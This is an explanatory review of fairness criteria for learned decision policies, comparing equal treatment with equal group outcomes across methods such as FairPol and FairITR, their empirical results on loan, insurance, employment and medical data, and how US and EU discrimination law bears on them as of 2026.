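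Features adjusted separately can still reveal a lot about gender in combination. Suppose women who rank high on earnings also rank high on experience, while men who rank high on earnings rank low on experience. Half of each gender is in the upper half on each feature, but a tree that selects people in the upper half on both selects half of the women and none of the men. Adjusting each feature given the others would prevent this, but Bearth and colleagues consider the necessary distributions too hard to estimate without strong assumptions. They therefore adjust the features separately and accept that the policy may not be fully independent of gender.

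### Learning the decision and its fairness together

FairPol finalizes its representation before training the policy, so it can discard information useful for the decision. FairITR, the method by Chen and colleagues, trains the representation and policy together and can choose among more than two treatments.

Its value objective uses inverse-propensity weights but turns the task into a kind of classification. For each past record in which the rule would choose a different treatment from the one the person received, the loss increases by

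outcome / propensity of the treatment received

Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the estimated policy value. A rule has a lower average loss when it repeats past treatments that turned out well, especially unusual ones. A count of disagreements with past treatments is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so FairITR uses a smoother substitute.

The network represents each treatment as a fixed direction. With three treatments, these directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The network turns a person's characteristics into a point in the same plane, and the rule chooses the treatment whose direction best matches that point.

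FairITR, like FairPol, uses a detector to predict gender, here from the last internal layer of the decision network, and training reduces the information about gender in that layer. Because this kind of training can be unstable, Chen and colleagues also penalize the covariance between gender and the network's output, which is zero when the average output is the same for women and men.

Equal average outputs do not guarantee equal treatment rates. Suppose there are two treatments and the rule gives the first to everyone with a positive output. If 90% of women have an output of 1 and 10% have −9, while half of men have 1 and half have −1, both groups average zero. The covariance penalty is then zero even though 90% of women and 50% of men get the first treatment, and only the detector can pick up this kind of difference.

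Chen and colleagues measure the remaining unfairness by adding the absolute differences between the groups' rates for each treatment and halving the total. Suppose women are split 50%, 30% and 20% between three courses and men 30%, 30% and 40%. The disparity is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so a fifth of either group would have to switch courses to match the other.

A disparity of zero means only that the rates are equal, and the network can equalize them by using gender, which it receives as an input. FairITR also has no term for group values, so it does not limit the value gap.

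## What happened when the criteria were applied to data?

Researchers have tested these criteria on simulated loan applications and on records from insurance, training, employment services, medicine and marketing. Action fairness removed almost all of one group's benefit in the simulated loans but made little difference to group values in the health insurance data. In two other datasets, it also made outcomes more equal. The remaining studies measured only whether decisions were equal.

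### Simulated loans: equal treatment doubles the gap

Frauen and colleagues generated 3,000 loan applications, trained FairPol on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Each applicant has two covariates. One, which could be a credit score, is unrelated to gender. The other, which could be income, ranges from −1 to 0 for one gender and from 0 to 1 for the other, so it reveals every applicant's gender. Deleting the gender column would therefore not restrict the lender. The conditional version of action fairness would permit any policy, and only the independence version would rule any out.

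The table gives averages over five runs, with outcomes multiplied by ten as in the paper. The researchers calculated the first two policies from the true effects of the loans, and FairPol learned the other three using the doubly robust score.

| Policy | Policy value | Worse-off group | Other group | Gap in lending rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 24 points |
| Best action-fair policy | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 0 |
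| FairPol, action fairness only | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 | 2.3 points |
| FairPol, with the equal-value rule | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 2.6 points |
| FairPol, with the max-min rule | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.3 points |

Under action fairness, the better-off group keeps all its value while the other group loses nearly all of its own, so the value gap doubles from 0.72 to 1.45. The increase comes from lending to the quarter of applicants with the highest credit scores. A loan raises their outcome by 0.3 in the better-off group and lowers it by 0.3 in the other. On the table's scale, lending to all of them adds 0.25 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.75 to the better-off group's value and subtracts 0.75 from the other's. The unrestricted lender lends only to those who benefit, but an action-fair lender has to treat both groups alike. It lends to all of them because the better-off group makes up about 70% of applicants.

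Under the max-min rule, the lender refuses this quarter in both groups. Compared with the action-fair policy, this transfers about 0.7 in value from one group to the other. Compared with the unrestricted policy, it is levelling down, because the better-off group loses half its value and the other group gains nothing. Frauen and colleagues write that the worst-off group gets more under the max-min policy than under the unrestricted policy, but in their table it gets 0.73 under max-min and 0.74 under the unrestricted policy. Their lemma implies that max-min could not give it more.

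The policy for the equal-value rule reflects a failure of training rather than a compromise, because a much better policy was available. FairPol was supposed to maximise the policy value minus half the gap. By that measure, the policy it found scores 0.86 − 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.49, while the max-min policy scores 0.73 because it has no gap.

The action-fairness column in the paper's main results table could mislead a reader, because its entries for the policies with a value-fairness rule are the differences between the two group values. For example, the equal-value policy's entry of 0.75 is 1.09 minus 0.34. The lending gaps given above for those policies come from an appendix. The published formula for the outcomes also doesn't reproduce the table. Under the unrestricted policy, it would give the better-off group about 3.4 and the worse-off group about 3.7, so the researchers probably used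 a different formula for applicants with lower credit scores.

These results assume that the lender knows the true effects of its loans and how it made its past decisions. When Frauen and colleagues estimated these from the data instead, the inverse-propensity and doubly robust scores gave almost the same results. The direct score was less reliable. Its action-fair policies gave the groups 0.34 and 1.11 on average, and both figures varied by about 0.35 between runs. With only 1,000 applications, the lending gap under action fairness rose to about 5 points and varied even more. The max-min policy gave both groups about 0.73 in all these tests.

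### Health insurance in Oregon: almost nothing moves

Frauen and colleagues also used records of 24,646 people from the Oregon health insurance experiment. The action is signing up for Medicaid. The outcome is a person's out-of-pocket medical costs over six months, where lower is better. The policy may use age, language, earlier emergency visits and two details of how people joined the lottery.

| Policy | Policy value | Men | Women | Value gap |
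|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.165 | 0.064 |
| FairPol, action fairness only | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| FairPol, with the equal-value rule | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| FairPol, with the max-min rule | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.057 |

Action fairness lowered the rank correlation between gender and the policy's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015, but the group values hardly changed. Adding the equal-value rule made no difference. The max-min rule raised men's value by 0.007 compared with action fairness alone, but men's value under that rule varied by 0.011 between runs. Even if the improvement is real, men are no better off than under the unrestricted policy, and women are slightly worse off.

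The differences are small partly because both the unrestricted and the max-min policy recommend Medicaid to most people, so fairness conditions change few decisions. The max-min policy recommends it slightly less often to older people and to those with few emergency visits. Frauen and colleagues infer that free insurance does little for some men in these groups.

As in the simulation, the action fairness entries for the two policies with a value-fairness rule are actually value gaps. No appendix gives the missing action fairness figures this time, so readers can't tell whether those policies treated women and men alike.

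Using enrolment as the action also loses the benefit of randomization, because a lottery decided who could enrol but people chose whether to sign up. People who expect large medical bills have more reason to sign up, and the five covariates contain little about health. The estimated effect of insurance may therefore partly reflect differences between people who sign up and people who don't. As with the vaccine prices, low spending may just mean that people went without care they couldn't afford.

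### Car insurance and business training: equal treatment also helps outcomes

Bian and colleagues found that the two criteria mostly agreed in their two datasets. The first covers 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, 28% of them women, and the action is to classify each customer as high-risk or low-risk. The second covers 335 North American undergraduates who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome is whether they worked in the startup sector straight afterwards.

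The table gives the researchers' two measures of unfairness, the mean squared differences in decisions and in expected outcomes between women and men with the same covariates. The two policies that each use only one criterion come from versions of Viviano and Bradic's method, and the last policy comes from double fairness learning.

| Policy | Insurance: value | Action unfairness | Value unfairness | Training: value | Action unfairness | Value unfairness |
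|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Value fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both criteria | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The policies in the simulations make definite decisions, so action unfairness is the share of people whose decision depends on their gender. The unrestricted policy would put a third of the insurance customers in a different risk class if their gender were different, and would reverse the admission decision for two thirds of the students. Ignoring gender removes this dependence and cuts value unfairness by about two thirds for the customers and five sixths for the students. Pursuing value fairness alone reduces action unfairness in both datasets, but the decisions for a third of the students still depend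 on gender.

This agreement is partly due to how Bian and colleagues measure value fairness. They compare women and men with the same covariates, which excludes any gap that arises because women and men have different covariates. The remaining gap combines differences in outcomes that existed before the decision, differences in how women and men respond to it, and the effect of treating them differently. Action fairness removes the last of these, which can be most of the remaining gap when the unrestricted policy relies heavily on gender.

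In their simulations, Bian and colleagues found that policies that pursued only one of the criteria did badly on the other. For example, two people, one from each group, whose covariates are both zero have outcomes that differ by 1.5 without the action. The action adds 1 to the lower outcome and 0.2 to the higher one. Treating both people leaves a gap of 0.7, while treating only the person who is behind leaves a gap of 0.5, so the smallest gap requires unequal treatment. With training sets of 200 people, double fairness learning still came close to the unrestricted policy's value while being much fairer on both measures.

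#### What the fairer policies cost

In the insurance data, the policy that considers both criteria lowers the company's value by 0.78, or about 8%. Bian and colleagues call this a modest reduction in one place, which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that it does not compromise revenue. The action-only row somewhat overstates how much value the company loses through equal treatment, because another method in their comparison, which minimises a weighted sum of the two kinds of unfairness, reached −10.17 with an action unfairness that also rounds to zero.

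In the training data, considering only one criterion reduces the policy value by about a third, while considering both barely reduces it. The combined policy is less fair than the action-only policy on both measures, and it achieves a higher value because the method tolerates some unfairness. If Bian and colleagues used the same margin formula as for the insurance data, the margin with 335 students is about 0.26, more than the combined policy's total unfairness of 0.15. That would have left the method plenty of room to choose a policy for its value.

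The trade-off depends on the researchers' cap of 179 admissions. Without the cap, the best policy would admit everyone and so be perfectly action-fair. The results don't give separate values for women and men in either dataset, so value unfairness could have fallen because one group gained or because the other lost.

#### What the insurance premiums leave out

The insurance records contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with the formula

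min(500 × coverage + 100 × claims/exposure + 20 × gender, 5000)

Here exposure is the length of time the insurance policy was active, and gender is presumably 1 for men, as in the paper's example. The company's reward is the premium minus the cost of the customer's claims.

The researchers built a gender difference into the data, so finding one isn't evidence about Belgian insurers. A more serious problem is that the formula contains no term for the risk class. Moving a customer from high-risk to low-risk would not change their premium, and nothing in the set-up suggests that it would change their claims. So the estimated effect of the classification is probably just the difference between customers the old system put in different classes. The data can show that the method finds policies that score well on its measures, but not how a fairer classification would affect customers.

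The training data describe a real decision and a real outcome, but only 89 of the applicants were women, and about 50 of them were admitted. If a fifth of the 89 went on to work in startups, the standard error of the programme's estimated effect on women is about 9 percentage points. Bian and colleagues mention that Lyons and Zhang, who first analysed these data, found only a minimal short-term effect on minority groups. The tables give no standard errors for any policy.

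### Swiss job seekers: a cost of less than one day's work

Bearth and colleagues estimated how much employment unemployed people would lose if a policy had to satisfy action fairness. Their data cover 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The outcome is the number of months each person worked in the 31 months after a programme began. A policy assigns each person to one of five kinds of programme, such as computer or vocational courses, or to none. The four groups are Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women.

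The researchers kept a fifth of the sample for testing. The last column of the table gives Cramér's V, which is 0 if all groups get the same mix of programmes and 1 if group and programme are perfectly associated.

| Allocation | Months in work | Association with group |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.528 | 0.065 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
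| Tree that leaves them out | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Fair tree that staff can read | 17.884 | 0.087 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.174 | 0.097 |
| The same, with a fairness adjustment | 18.152 | 0.028 |

Replacing the tree that uses gender and nationality with the fair tree loses 0.025 months of work per person, which is less than a day. Giving everyone a computer course, which is perfectly action-fair, loses only 0.036 months, or about a day. These trees gain almost nothing by distinguishing between people, so a rule that limits how they do so can't reduce time in work by much.

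Comparing the last two rows is a better test because there is a larger gain that fairness could reduce. Choosing the best estimated programme for each person adds 0.30 months to what a computer course for everyone achieves, and the fair version keeps 0.28 of them. Action fairness therefore reduces the gain only slightly in these data, even when the policy makes fuller use of individual differences, although staff could not easily follow or explain either policy.

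The average loss was less than a day, but some people saw larger changes. When Bearth and colleagues compared the fair tree with one without a fairness adjustment, some types of job seekers gained and others lost. Most of these changes affected people with a weaker attachment to the labour market. The fair tree mainly redistributes opportunities within this group, without shifting resources between it and people with stronger prospects.

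The fair tree's decisions are also slightly less equal than the caseworkers' decisions by the association measure. The difference may not matter much, because the caseworkers offered three quarters of people no programme. But the fair tree's decisions are still clearly related to group membership, probably because the method adjusts age, earnings and education separately.

The much larger gain over the caseworkers, about 3.4 months, is the least certain figure. The fair tree sends 87% of job seekers to a computer course, but caseworkers sent 1.4% of people there. If that share holds for the whole sample, the estimates for this course depend on about 900 people, who may have differed from other job seekers in ways the records don't capture. A course might also help less once most of a person's competitors have taken it, and the study sets no limit on the number of places. The study evaluates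 only action fairness, so it doesn't establish whether the policies narrowed the gap in months worked.

### Is it enough to drop the sensitive attribute?

In the Swiss data, leaving gender and nationality out of the tree reduced the association with group from 0.459 to 0.266. The fairness adjustment then reduced it to 0.087 without lowering the average number of months in work. In the simulated loans, leaving out gender would not have helped, because gender can be determined exactly from income.

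Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for four standard methods on three datasets. The first covers 5,735 critically ill patients. The decision is whether to use a heart catheter within 24 hours, the outcome is 30-day survival, and the groups are patients with and without private insurance. The second is a randomised marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and three strategies. The outcome is a visit to the retailer's website, and the groups are customers who had or had not bought women's merchandise in the previous year. The third is a randomised trial of 19,435 stroke patients, with four combinations of aspirin and heparin. The outcome is being alive and independent after six months, and the groups are patients in richer and poorer countries.

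The table gives the treatment disparity, the share of one group that would have to change treatment to match the other. Where there are two figures, the second is the disparity after dropping the sensitive attribute. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Heart catheters | Marketing | Stroke drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 0.100 → 0.086 | 0.327 → 0.277 | 0.067 → 0.044 |
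| Outcome-weighted learning | 0.046 → 0.072 | 0.441 → 0.419 | 0.187 → 0.052 |
| Outcome-weighted learning with a more general loss | 0.099 → 0.108 | 0.498 → 0.478 | 0.224 → 0.076 |
| A framework that combines several refinements | 0.046 → 0.045 | 0.169 → 0.212 | 0.119 → 0.066 |
| FairPol | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| FairITR | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.037 |

Dropping the attribute reduced the disparity a great deal for the stroke drugs but only a little for the marketing strategies, probably because a customer's other purchases are a good predictor of whether they bought women's merchandise. For the heart catheters, it slightly increased the disparity for two methods, though by little compared with the variation between runs. A decision maker can't know in advance which case applies, so they have to measure the disparity after dropping the attribute.

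FairITR had the lowest disparity in two datasets, and FairPol in the third. Neither lost much in average outcomes. In the marketing data, for example, 18.3% of customers would visit the website under FairITR, compared with 18.4% under the best of the other methods, a difference about as large as the standard error. FairPol had to be adapted for this comparison because the original handles only two possible actions.

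In the stroke data, FairITR and FairPol had higher average outcomes than any of the methods without a fairness condition. A fairness condition can't raise the highest value a policy could reach, because it only removes options. The advantage must come from something else, such as the type of neural network or a training penalty that happens to reduce overfitting. So these comparisons don't isolate how much fairness lowers the average outcome. Measuring that would require comparing FairITR with the same network trained without its fairness terms.

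The heart catheter results also need checking. The average outcomes are around 0.35, which would mean that only about a third of patients survive for 30 days under the learned policies. That seems low even for critically ill people. If the researchers accidentally coded death as 1 and survival as 0, the methods learned to choose the worse treatment, and the comparison of average outcomes is reversed. The treatment disparities would still be correct, but for policies that nobody would want to use.

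In these data, equal treatment across types of health insurance is a recognisable goal, but it is less clear why a retailer should send the same messages to people with different tastes, or why stroke patients in richer and poorer countries should receive each drug at the same rate if their medical needs differ. Chen and colleagues report average outcomes for everyone together, so their main results don't show whether equal treatment rates brought the groups' outcomes closer.

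### What a follow-up study would take

All four research teams estimated the results of fair policies from simulations or from records of decisions that other people had made. None of them put a fair policy into use and then followed up the people it affected. The randomised marketing and stroke data come from trials of the treatments, and no trial compared a fair policy with an unrestricted one.

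An employment office could run such a trial by assigning some job seekers according to the fair tree and leaving the rest to caseworkers. Suppose months in work have a standard deviation of 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting the estimated gain of 3.4 months, the office would need about 200 people per arm. If half of them were women, detecting a one-month change in the gap between women and men would take about 9,000 people per arm, which is feasible for a national programme. Detecting the 0.025-month loss from action fairness would take more than three million people per arm.

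## Which criterion do the law and the public ask for?

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe mostly regulates decisions, so it is closer to action fairness than to value fairness. Neither system generally requires a lender to check whether its loans benefited women as much as men. Survey evidence is mixed. Many people dislike the use of race or gender in decisions, but some change their minds when they learn that ignoring these traits can hurt the groups they want to protect.

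### Treatment and impact in American law

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason.

The main statute for lenders is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, implements it through Regulation B and rewrote parts of that regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the new commentary, age is the only protected characteristic that a statistical credit score may use, and older applicants can't lose points for it. A lender therefore has to leave gender out of its score, and doing so is enough to meet the conditional version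 of action fairness.

Disparate-treatment law also covers motives, which the conditional version leaves out. Corbett-Davies and Goel's imaginary bank, which judged applicants by neighbourhood to turn down a minority, met the conditional version. It would nevertheless break the law, because the CFPB still bans neutral criteria that a lender uses as proxies, intending to help or hurt a protected group.

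The counterfactual version has no close match. American courts ask whether an employer would have made the same decision if a worker's sex had been different, but they usually hold the worker's qualifications fixed. A court would compare Nancy, who scored 59, with a man who also scored 59, without asking whether she would have scored 50 as a man.

Disparate impact is closest to the independence version. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal employment guidelines, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The lender that gives loans only to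 engineering applicants would easily fail this test, since it lends to 40% of women and 80% of men.

But the lender could defend itself by showing that an applicant's subject predicts repayment well. The challenger could then propose a different rule that predicts repayment about as well and leaves a smaller gap. The lender could not use this defence under the independence version.

In most cases, "impact" refers to how many people in each group get the job or the loan, not to its value to them. In the first loan example by Frauen and colleagues, the best action-fair policy lends to half of the women and half of the men. A court comparing lending rates would find nothing wrong, although every loan to a woman leaves her worse off. Housing cases sometimes also consider value. In the dispute behind *Inclusive Communities*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, a Texas agency had supported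 subsidised homes mainly in Black inner-city areas and rarely in white suburbs. The complaint was partly about what the homes were worth to the people living in them.

### Equal value usually requires using gender

The lender whose loans are worth most to engineers can equalise women's and men's average gains without using gender. But under the best such policy, it refuses four in five engineering applicants, and women and men each gain only 1,000 dollars on average.

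A lender that is allowed to use gender can leave both groups far better off than the gender-blind policy does. It lends to every woman and to all but 32 of the 80 men who want to study engineering, and both groups gain 2,600 dollars on average. But it refuses those 32 men because they are men, which is disparate treatment.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, made the general argument for prediction. They studied methods that use the sensitive attribute during training but produce a rule that ignores it. (FairPol, the method by Frauen and colleagues, also works this way.) They found three problems:

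- If other covariates are correlated with the attribute, the rule treats the groups differently anyway, through those covariates.
- If the covariates only partly reveal who belongs to which group, the rule discriminates between members of the same group.
- The rule generally gives up more accuracy for a given degree of equality than one that uses the attribute openly.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) mentions hair length as an example of the first two. An employer that wants to hire more women without using gender may end up with a model that gives points for long hair, which helps long-haired men but not short-haired women. The lender's gender-blind policy has the same defect, because it tries to help women on average by refusing 32 of the 40 women who want to study engineering.

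Lipton and colleagues studied equal selection rates, so their results don't automatically apply to equal group values. A lender can sometimes equalise group values without using gender or a strange rule. But the salary example suggests that the same problems are likely whenever the lender has to rely on proxies.

A gender-blind rule may not be legally safe either. The CFPB's ban on intentional proxies covers criteria designed to advantage or disadvantage people. If a lender adjusts the weight on each subject until enough women qualify, a rejected man could argue that the lender designed the weights to favour women.

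*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how trying to avoid one kind of discrimination can lead to the other. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted, and the city said it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results because of the candidates' race was itself disparate treatment, since the city didn't have strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

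Since 1991, federal law has barred American employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or setting different cut-offs, by race or sex. The policy trees by Bearth and colleagues use separate earnings thresholds for women and men. An employer that did the same with scores on a hiring test would break this law.

#### What a lender may still do for women

American lending law made one exception that comes closer to value fairness. Under a special purpose credit programme, a lender can reserve loans for a class of people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. The lender could openly consider sex or race in such a programme, although the test is access to credit rather than how the credit affects people.

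The CFPB now bars for-profit lenders from reserving loans in this way by race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still reserve loans by age or religion, for example, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been refused because of that characteristic. The ban doesn't cover programmes run by non-profits or authorised by government. A bank with 100 loans therefore cannot set aside 60 for women to equalise average gains, but a charity might be able to if its programme met the remaining conditions.

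Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic, and under the new text, encouraging one group doesn't count as discouraging the others. So a bank can use advertising to invite women to apply without violating that provision, then judge all applications by the same rule. If too few women apply because they don't know about the loans, such advertising may raise women's group value more than any change to the score.

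### American disparate-impact rules in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and to start repealing the regulations behind it. It describes equal treatment as a guarantee of "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". Its main examples of outcomes are hiring decisions, so the equality of outcomes it rejects is closer to the independence version of action fairness than to value fairness.

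The order also makes an argument much like Lipton and colleagues', but draws the opposite lesson. It reasons that because organisations can't easily equalise results without considering race, they should not have to equalise them. Lipton and colleagues show that an organisation pursuing equal rates will do so more effectively if it uses the attribute, but they don't establish whether equal rates are worth pursuing.

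#### Lending

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect 90 days later. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977. It now states that the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The CFPB mainly argues that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics but, unlike the employment and housing statutes, has no language about the effects of a lender's practices. It also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider protected characteristics and to avoid new methods. Opponents reply that the act does contain language about effects, and that the congressional reports behind it support their reading. A 1976 Senate report, citing *Griggs*, said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices.

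The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers disparate impact. Its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* made judges, rather than agencies, the final interpreters of statutes, so a court could still find that it does. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit.

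The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

#### Federally funded programmes

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many hospitals, schools and transport systems. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department also adopted a final rule on disparate impact in 2026 (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate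 Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

These repeals matter more than they would in employment, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI and left enforcement to the agencies. If a hospital's algorithm now sends fewer Black patients to a care programme without anyone intending it, there may be no federal body willing to object on Title VI grounds.

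#### Housing and employment

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. In 2013 it had set out a standard procedure for such claims, including what each side has to prove (HUD, 2026). In late April, Lehman (2026) wrote in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to judge claims without that guidance if the proposal became final. Courts could still hear the claims, because *Inclusive Communities* recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act itself.

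Employment law is harder for an administration to change. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment part of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can keep bringing claims even if federal agencies don't.

State law is another constraint. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The executive order directs the federal attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. A national lender that stopped measuring gaps in lending rates because Regulation B changed would take a considerable risk.

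### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. "Particular disadvantage" could include low benefit from a decision, but courts have usually compared the shares of women and men a rule affects.

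The equality directives also allow positive action, which means measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic, but the Court of Justice has limited its use in hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each male candidate's circumstances. An automated policy that adds a fixed bonus for women looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* than the one in *Marschall*, unless a person can review the result.

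An organisation also needs data on sensitive characteristics to find out whether its policy is unfair, but European data protection law restricts the use of some such data, including data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment systems. Providers of these systems may process restricted data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they delete the data afterwards. Gender is not among the restricted characteristics, so a lender doesn't need the exception to compare women and men.

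This permission fits methods that need the sensitive attribute in training but not in the finished policy. It does not authorise a lender to set different standards for different ethnic groups. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. It also proposed extending the permission to other AI systems.

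### When a court made insurers ignore gender

In the *Test-Achats* case, a court imposed action fairness. A 2004 directive barred European insurers from charging women and men different premiums because of their sex, but it let member states permit such differences if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of this exemption. In March 2011, the Court of Justice struck the exemption down with effect from 21 December 2012.

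The court objected that the exemption had no time limit, so member states could have kept unequal premiums forever under a directive meant to end them. It didn't find that the statistics were wrong, or that statistical discrimination is always unlawful.

The Supreme Court had reached a similar result for American pensions in *Manhart* (1978). A Los Angeles employer made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The court held that employment law protects individuals, and noted that many women do not live as long as the average man.

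Suppose that men's car insurance claims average 600 euros a year and women's average 400, that equal numbers of men and women are insured, and that insurers make no profit. Each group pays the cost of its own claims if premiums are separate, while everyone pays 500 euros if there is a single premium.

Whether this is fairer in value depends on the measure. Women and men now pay the same premium on average, but women pay 100 euros more than their claims and men pay 100 euros less, so women now get less for their money than men do.

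Insurers could also make more use of other covariates. The Commission's guidelines on the ruling allowed them to keep using factors that are correlated with sex, such as engine size, if these are risk factors in their own right. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women drive cars with large engines, and that engine size makes no difference to claims once gender is known. An insurer that charges by engine size will set premiums of 560 euros for large engines and 440 for small ones. Men then pay 536 on average and women 464. The insurer ignores gender, but the 72-euro gap is still more than a third of the original 200 euros. Under the guidelines, this insurer should not charge by engine size, because here it is only a proxy for gender, but a regulator would need good data to tell.

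Something like this may have happened in Britain. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'*, the economist Stephen McDonald (2015) examined car insurance quotes from around the time of the change and found signs that insurers had begun to price young drivers' occupations in ways that tracked how many men and women worked in them. British price comparison firms also continued to report higher average premiums for men. That gap alone is weak evidence of proxies, since men may drive more or choose more expensive cars, which are legitimate reasons for a higher premium.

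The ruling also means that a Belgian insurer could not base new customers' premiums on the unrestricted policy learned by Bian and colleagues, because that policy uses gender.

### What people say when asked

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, asked people whether an algorithm should use race or gender to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Most opposed it. Other participants first read a short passage explaining that ignoring these traits could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants. Support for using the traits was substantially higher in this group, and the effect was about as large among lawyers and computer scientists as among the general public.

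This question measured support for the conditional version of action fairness. The results suggest that many people support it as a way of protecting disadvantaged groups, and will give it up if it doesn't protect them. But the passage presented only one side, and people might have changed their views less if they had also read that a man could stay in jail because of what other men had done.

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied a trade-off in online advertising for GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. Reaching Spanish speakers costs more per enrolment, so a campaign that maximises enrolments per dollar enrols disproportionately few of them. In a survey of 1,532 Americans, respondents generally preferred fewer total enrolments if more Spanish speakers would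 enrol.

The survey result is evidence against maximising the total regardless of who benefits. It isn't quite evidence for value fairness, because the survey counted enrolments, not how much food assistance helped each household. Respondents also didn't have to endorse rejecting anyone because of their language, and people may be more willing to pay for extra advertising than to refuse a qualified applicant.

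Two studies from 2019 tested formal definitions more directly. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked people how a lender should divide money between two applicants with different chances of repaying. People tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those chances over splitting it equally or giving it all to the safer applicant. When the researchers revealed the applicants' race, the answers also showed some support for affirmative action. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause had people compare algorithms that predicted reoffending or skin cancer. Equal rates of positive predictions matched their judgements better than equal error rates did.

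So the public seems to favour ignoring race and gender in one study, proportionality in another and equal rates in a third. The studies disagree partly because they asked about different decisions, and a loan, a medical diagnosis and a night in jail raise different concerns. A majority of the about 64,500 comments on the CFPB's lending proposal opposed the change, but this response is even harder to interpret because people who write to a regulator are not a random sample of the public.

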